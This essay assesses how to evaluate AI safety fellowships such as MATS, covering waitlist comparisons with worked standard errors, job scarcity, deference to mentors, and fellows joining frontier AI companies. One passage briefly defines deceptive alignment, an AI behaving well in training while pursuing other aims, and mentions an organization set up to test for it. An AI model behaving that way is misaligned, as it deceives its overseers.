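MATS already has most of what it needs for a better test. For summer 2026, its streams ranked 189 applicants, of whom MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted 63. Mentors had read all 189 applications and would have accepted any of the applicants. An evaluator could look them up about 18 months later, mostly from public profiles, and count how many in each group work full-time on AI safety.

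Some of the difference would be luck. The standard error measures how much a gap between two groups typically varies by chance:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares working in AI safety, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. If 80% of the 126 and 60% of the 63 waitlisted are in the field, the first term is 0.16/126, or 0.00127, and the second is 0.24/63, or 0.00381. The square root of their sum is 0.071, so the 20-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Statisticians usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. If 70% of the waitlisted are in the field, the 10-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance.

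| Waitlisted applicants in AI safety | Gap, if 80% of those offered places are | Standard errors, one cohort | Standard errors, three cohorts this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 65% | 15 points | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 10 points | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 5 points | 0.8 | 1.3 |

One cohort could therefore detect a large effect but would usually miss a moderate one. If the true gap were 10 points, a single cohort would show a statistically significant difference about three times in ten. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a year's applicants might be enough to detect a gap of that size. Detecting a 5-point effect, which could still matter to a funder, would take data from several years or several programs.

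The first group should include everyone who got an offer, even those who declined. People often decline because they have something better, so leaving them out would make the group weaker on average than the people MATS chose. In May 2026, 108 of the 126 people with offers had accepted. If nobody in the comparison group joined the program, a 10-point gap between the groups would mean an effect of about 12 points on those who took part.

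### Why the waitlist is an imperfect comparison

The most obvious flaw in this comparison favors MATS, since the streams ranked the waitlisted applicants lower. If the streams can tell who is better, some of the gap would have existed without the fellowship. But they probably can't tell very well near the cut-off. MATS found that applications only weakly predict mentors' later ratings. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and then rated them again with hindsight. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point out of ten.

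Other flaws would hide part of the effect. Some waitlisted people may have got places when others dropped out, and some will apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that streams ranked 15.2% of them compared with 6.2% of newcomers. A person on the waitlist in May 2026 could also have joined the autumn cohort or gone to Pivotal or ERA. The comparison would then measure MATS against the next best fellowship, which is useful to an applicant choosing between programs but less useful to Coefficient Giving, which pays for nearly all of them.

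Competition for jobs could produce a gap between fellows and waitlisted applicants even if the fellowship added no one to the field. Suppose that, without the fellowship, 70 of 100 fellows and 70 of 100 waitlisted applicants would find jobs in AI safety. If the fellowship helps ten fellows win jobs that would otherwise have gone to ten waitlisted applicants, the rates become 80% and 60%, the gap in the first row of the table, but the number of people working in AI safety is still 140.

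The test also provides little evidence about the best fellows, because it compares people near the margin, who matter most for deciding whether to fund 120 places or 100. One commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants for another program, ML4Good, said that the program exists mainly for its top three participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. No waitlisted applicant resembles those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive people are also the most likely to succeed without help. She is probably right about careers, but it is harder to tell whether the fellowships made the difference for organizations, as the case of Apollo shows.

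She proposes a more refined method, regression discontinuity, in which an evaluator plots applicants' outcomes against their scores and looks for a jump at the cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly identical, so a jump there would be the effect of getting in. MATS has a numerical score, but passing its cut-off in summer 2026 only allowed people to apply to streams, and streams almost never ranked those who had barely passed, so there would be no jump however good the program was. Only the streams' own lists decide who gets a place at MATS, so an evaluator would have to use the waitlist instead.

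A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. Another commenter suggested that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its strongest applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who won't work with people they did not choose, and that with only a few years before very capable AI, every cohort matters. This is a fair argument against a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, it supports looking up past applicants instead, which requires nothing from mentors. MATS would need the applicants' consent or some other legal basis for using their data, and it should publish its definition of success before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise it could do the analysis privately and publish only favorable results.

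MATS has application records back to summer 2024, so it could compare that year's fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out at the last stage, without waiting for the 2026 cohort.

### Jobs and supervisors may be scarcer than trainees

If the field has plenty of capable newcomers and few jobs for them, a fellowship mostly changes who gets hired. MATS's own research gives this objection a good deal of support. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that safety organizations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire only those who need very little supervision. Sometimes they had money for more staff but could not absorb them. A few large organizations could have absorbed more people but could not get the positions approved.

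MATS picked the organizations and reported its impressions rather than a count of their answers. But it has an interest in playing down a shortage of jobs for its own graduates, which makes the finding more credible. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programs in 2026 alone, at least four times the number of technical researchers that MATS thought the field had two years earlier.

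AI may make the problem worse. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Responding to worries about time, Bergal said that newcomers often do useful work in less than a year.

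Fellowships help with the shortage itself, which is the best reply to the whole objection. Employers who can't risk a bad hire want a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, and a fellowship provides one. Even if it added nobody to the field, it would save employers some of the work of searching and prevent some hiring mistakes. Some alumni also become supervisors or employers. Hobbhahn now mentors at MATS, and Apollo has jobs that did not exist before.

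This persuades me only in part, because the runner-up loses some of what a candidate gains from a good reference. Thomas-Walters suggests asking managers who hire an alumnus who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the alumnus had not applied. She found only one organization that had come close to doing this. 80,000 Hours, which also finds candidates for employers, counted 15 cases in which an organization hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

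The interviews also suggest that fellowships could screen researchers better. Some employers found three months too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. MATS's longer programs and its new residency should help with the first complaint.

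### Researchers, managers and policy staff

Most of these programs select and train people for research. Of the 126 people offered places at MATS in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical track, often along with other tracks, and only 17 had chosen policy and strategy. The field also needs people who run organizations, manage projects, make grants and work in government, and the best people for those jobs may be ones who would never be selected for a research program.

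Interviewees told MATS that demand is growing for people who manage research across organizations and turn it into practical action. For government work, they wanted people with experience inside government, because newcomers can't learn how an agency makes decisions, or when a proposal has a chance, just by reading. They recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they thought was much more useful than having them write a policy paper alone.

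The funder also has doubts. Bergal thinks many of the people whom research organizations such as Apollo, Redwood and METR are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to lead organizations that bring others into the field. She asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who did not know how many of them had the ability but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. It is a little odd for a funder to spend so much on training researchers if it thinks many researchers should be doing other work.

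Programs have begun to respond. MATS now has a track for founders and field-builders, and GovAI has an applied track. The first fellows on the MATS track finished only in December 2026, so nobody knows yet whether it works. A research background is often useful in these other jobs, since a manager who can't judge technical work will struggle to decide what to fund or drop. That is a reason for some researchers to move into management, but it doesn't justify making research the main way in.

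### Deference to mentors

One of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey said the most valuable part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers." This describes an apprenticeship well, but it is also what critics fear. If senior researchers are wrong about which dangers matter, their fellows will be wrong in the same way, and those fellows will be better placed than outsiders to get the next round of grants and jobs. A fellow who depends on a mentor for a reference also has little reason to argue with that mentor.

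MATS relies partly on the variety of its mentors, who represented ten research agendas in winter 2023-24. When choosing them, it also considered whether too many mentors with one style of research might steer the whole field. This variety does more to keep the field diverse than to broaden each fellow's views, since fellows may still repeat the views of their own mentor. The advisors who rate the mentors come from the same small community, as does the funder.

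The research plans and mixed discussion groups address the fellow's side of it. Employers seem to want more of this. In the 2025 interviews, they asked for researchers who could think about which dangers are plausible and what assumptions each agenda makes. Most of the technical organizations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

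Hobbhahn took his main concern from his mentor, Evan Hubinger, but worked out for himself what to do about it. During his fellowship he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Hubinger had been writing about that danger for years. Hobbhahn also decided that nobody was testing AI models for it, and he started an organization to do so, with Hubinger's encouragement. There is no way to tell how many other fellows worked out their own response to a mentor's concern.

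### Fellows who join the companies building advanced AI

The published placement rates count a safety job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a success. Some people well qualified to judge no longer agree. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to AI researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he calls this motivated reasoning. A fellow who has spent months hoping for a job at one of these companies could easily reason the same way.

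A month earlier, Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, had argued that competition pushes every AI company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, a new safety researcher may make a company's products easier to sell without making the company more cautious. Benton was leaving for METR to work on the problem from outside.

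Others think safety work matters most inside AI companies. A safety measure has to work in a real product without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code, and the interviewees told MATS that nobody can study this from outside the companies. One alumnus in the 2024 survey was leaving a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, hoping to do alignment research that would shape company policy and eventually regulation, and to gain experience and savings. Bergal's examples of people doing high-impact work include safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so at least one of the funder's grantmakers sees such jobs as a good result.

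Employees who stay can also speak out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning of a colleague who had quit. Employees who do this put pressure on a company that outsiders can't, though many may not be willing to take the risk.

The argument that some safety work can happen only inside the companies is weaker for fellows than for experienced engineers. According to the interviews, the companies mostly use their own engineers, who already know the systems, to fill the jobs that involve building safety measures into products. Former fellows more often compete for research positions, and much of that research can be done elsewhere. A fellow who wants one of the product safety jobs may first have to spend years as an ordinary engineer, helping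 to build those products.

In 2024, three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of those two also did alignment work. The three were a tiny share of the alumni who replied, but the program may have had the opposite effect on them from the one its donors wanted.

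The disagreement also affects the waitlist comparison. If fellows join AI companies more often than waitlisted applicants do, a count that includes those jobs will show a larger effect than one that leaves them out. An evaluator should publish both counts, so that readers who agree with Bengio and those who agree with the people who stayed can each use the relevant one.
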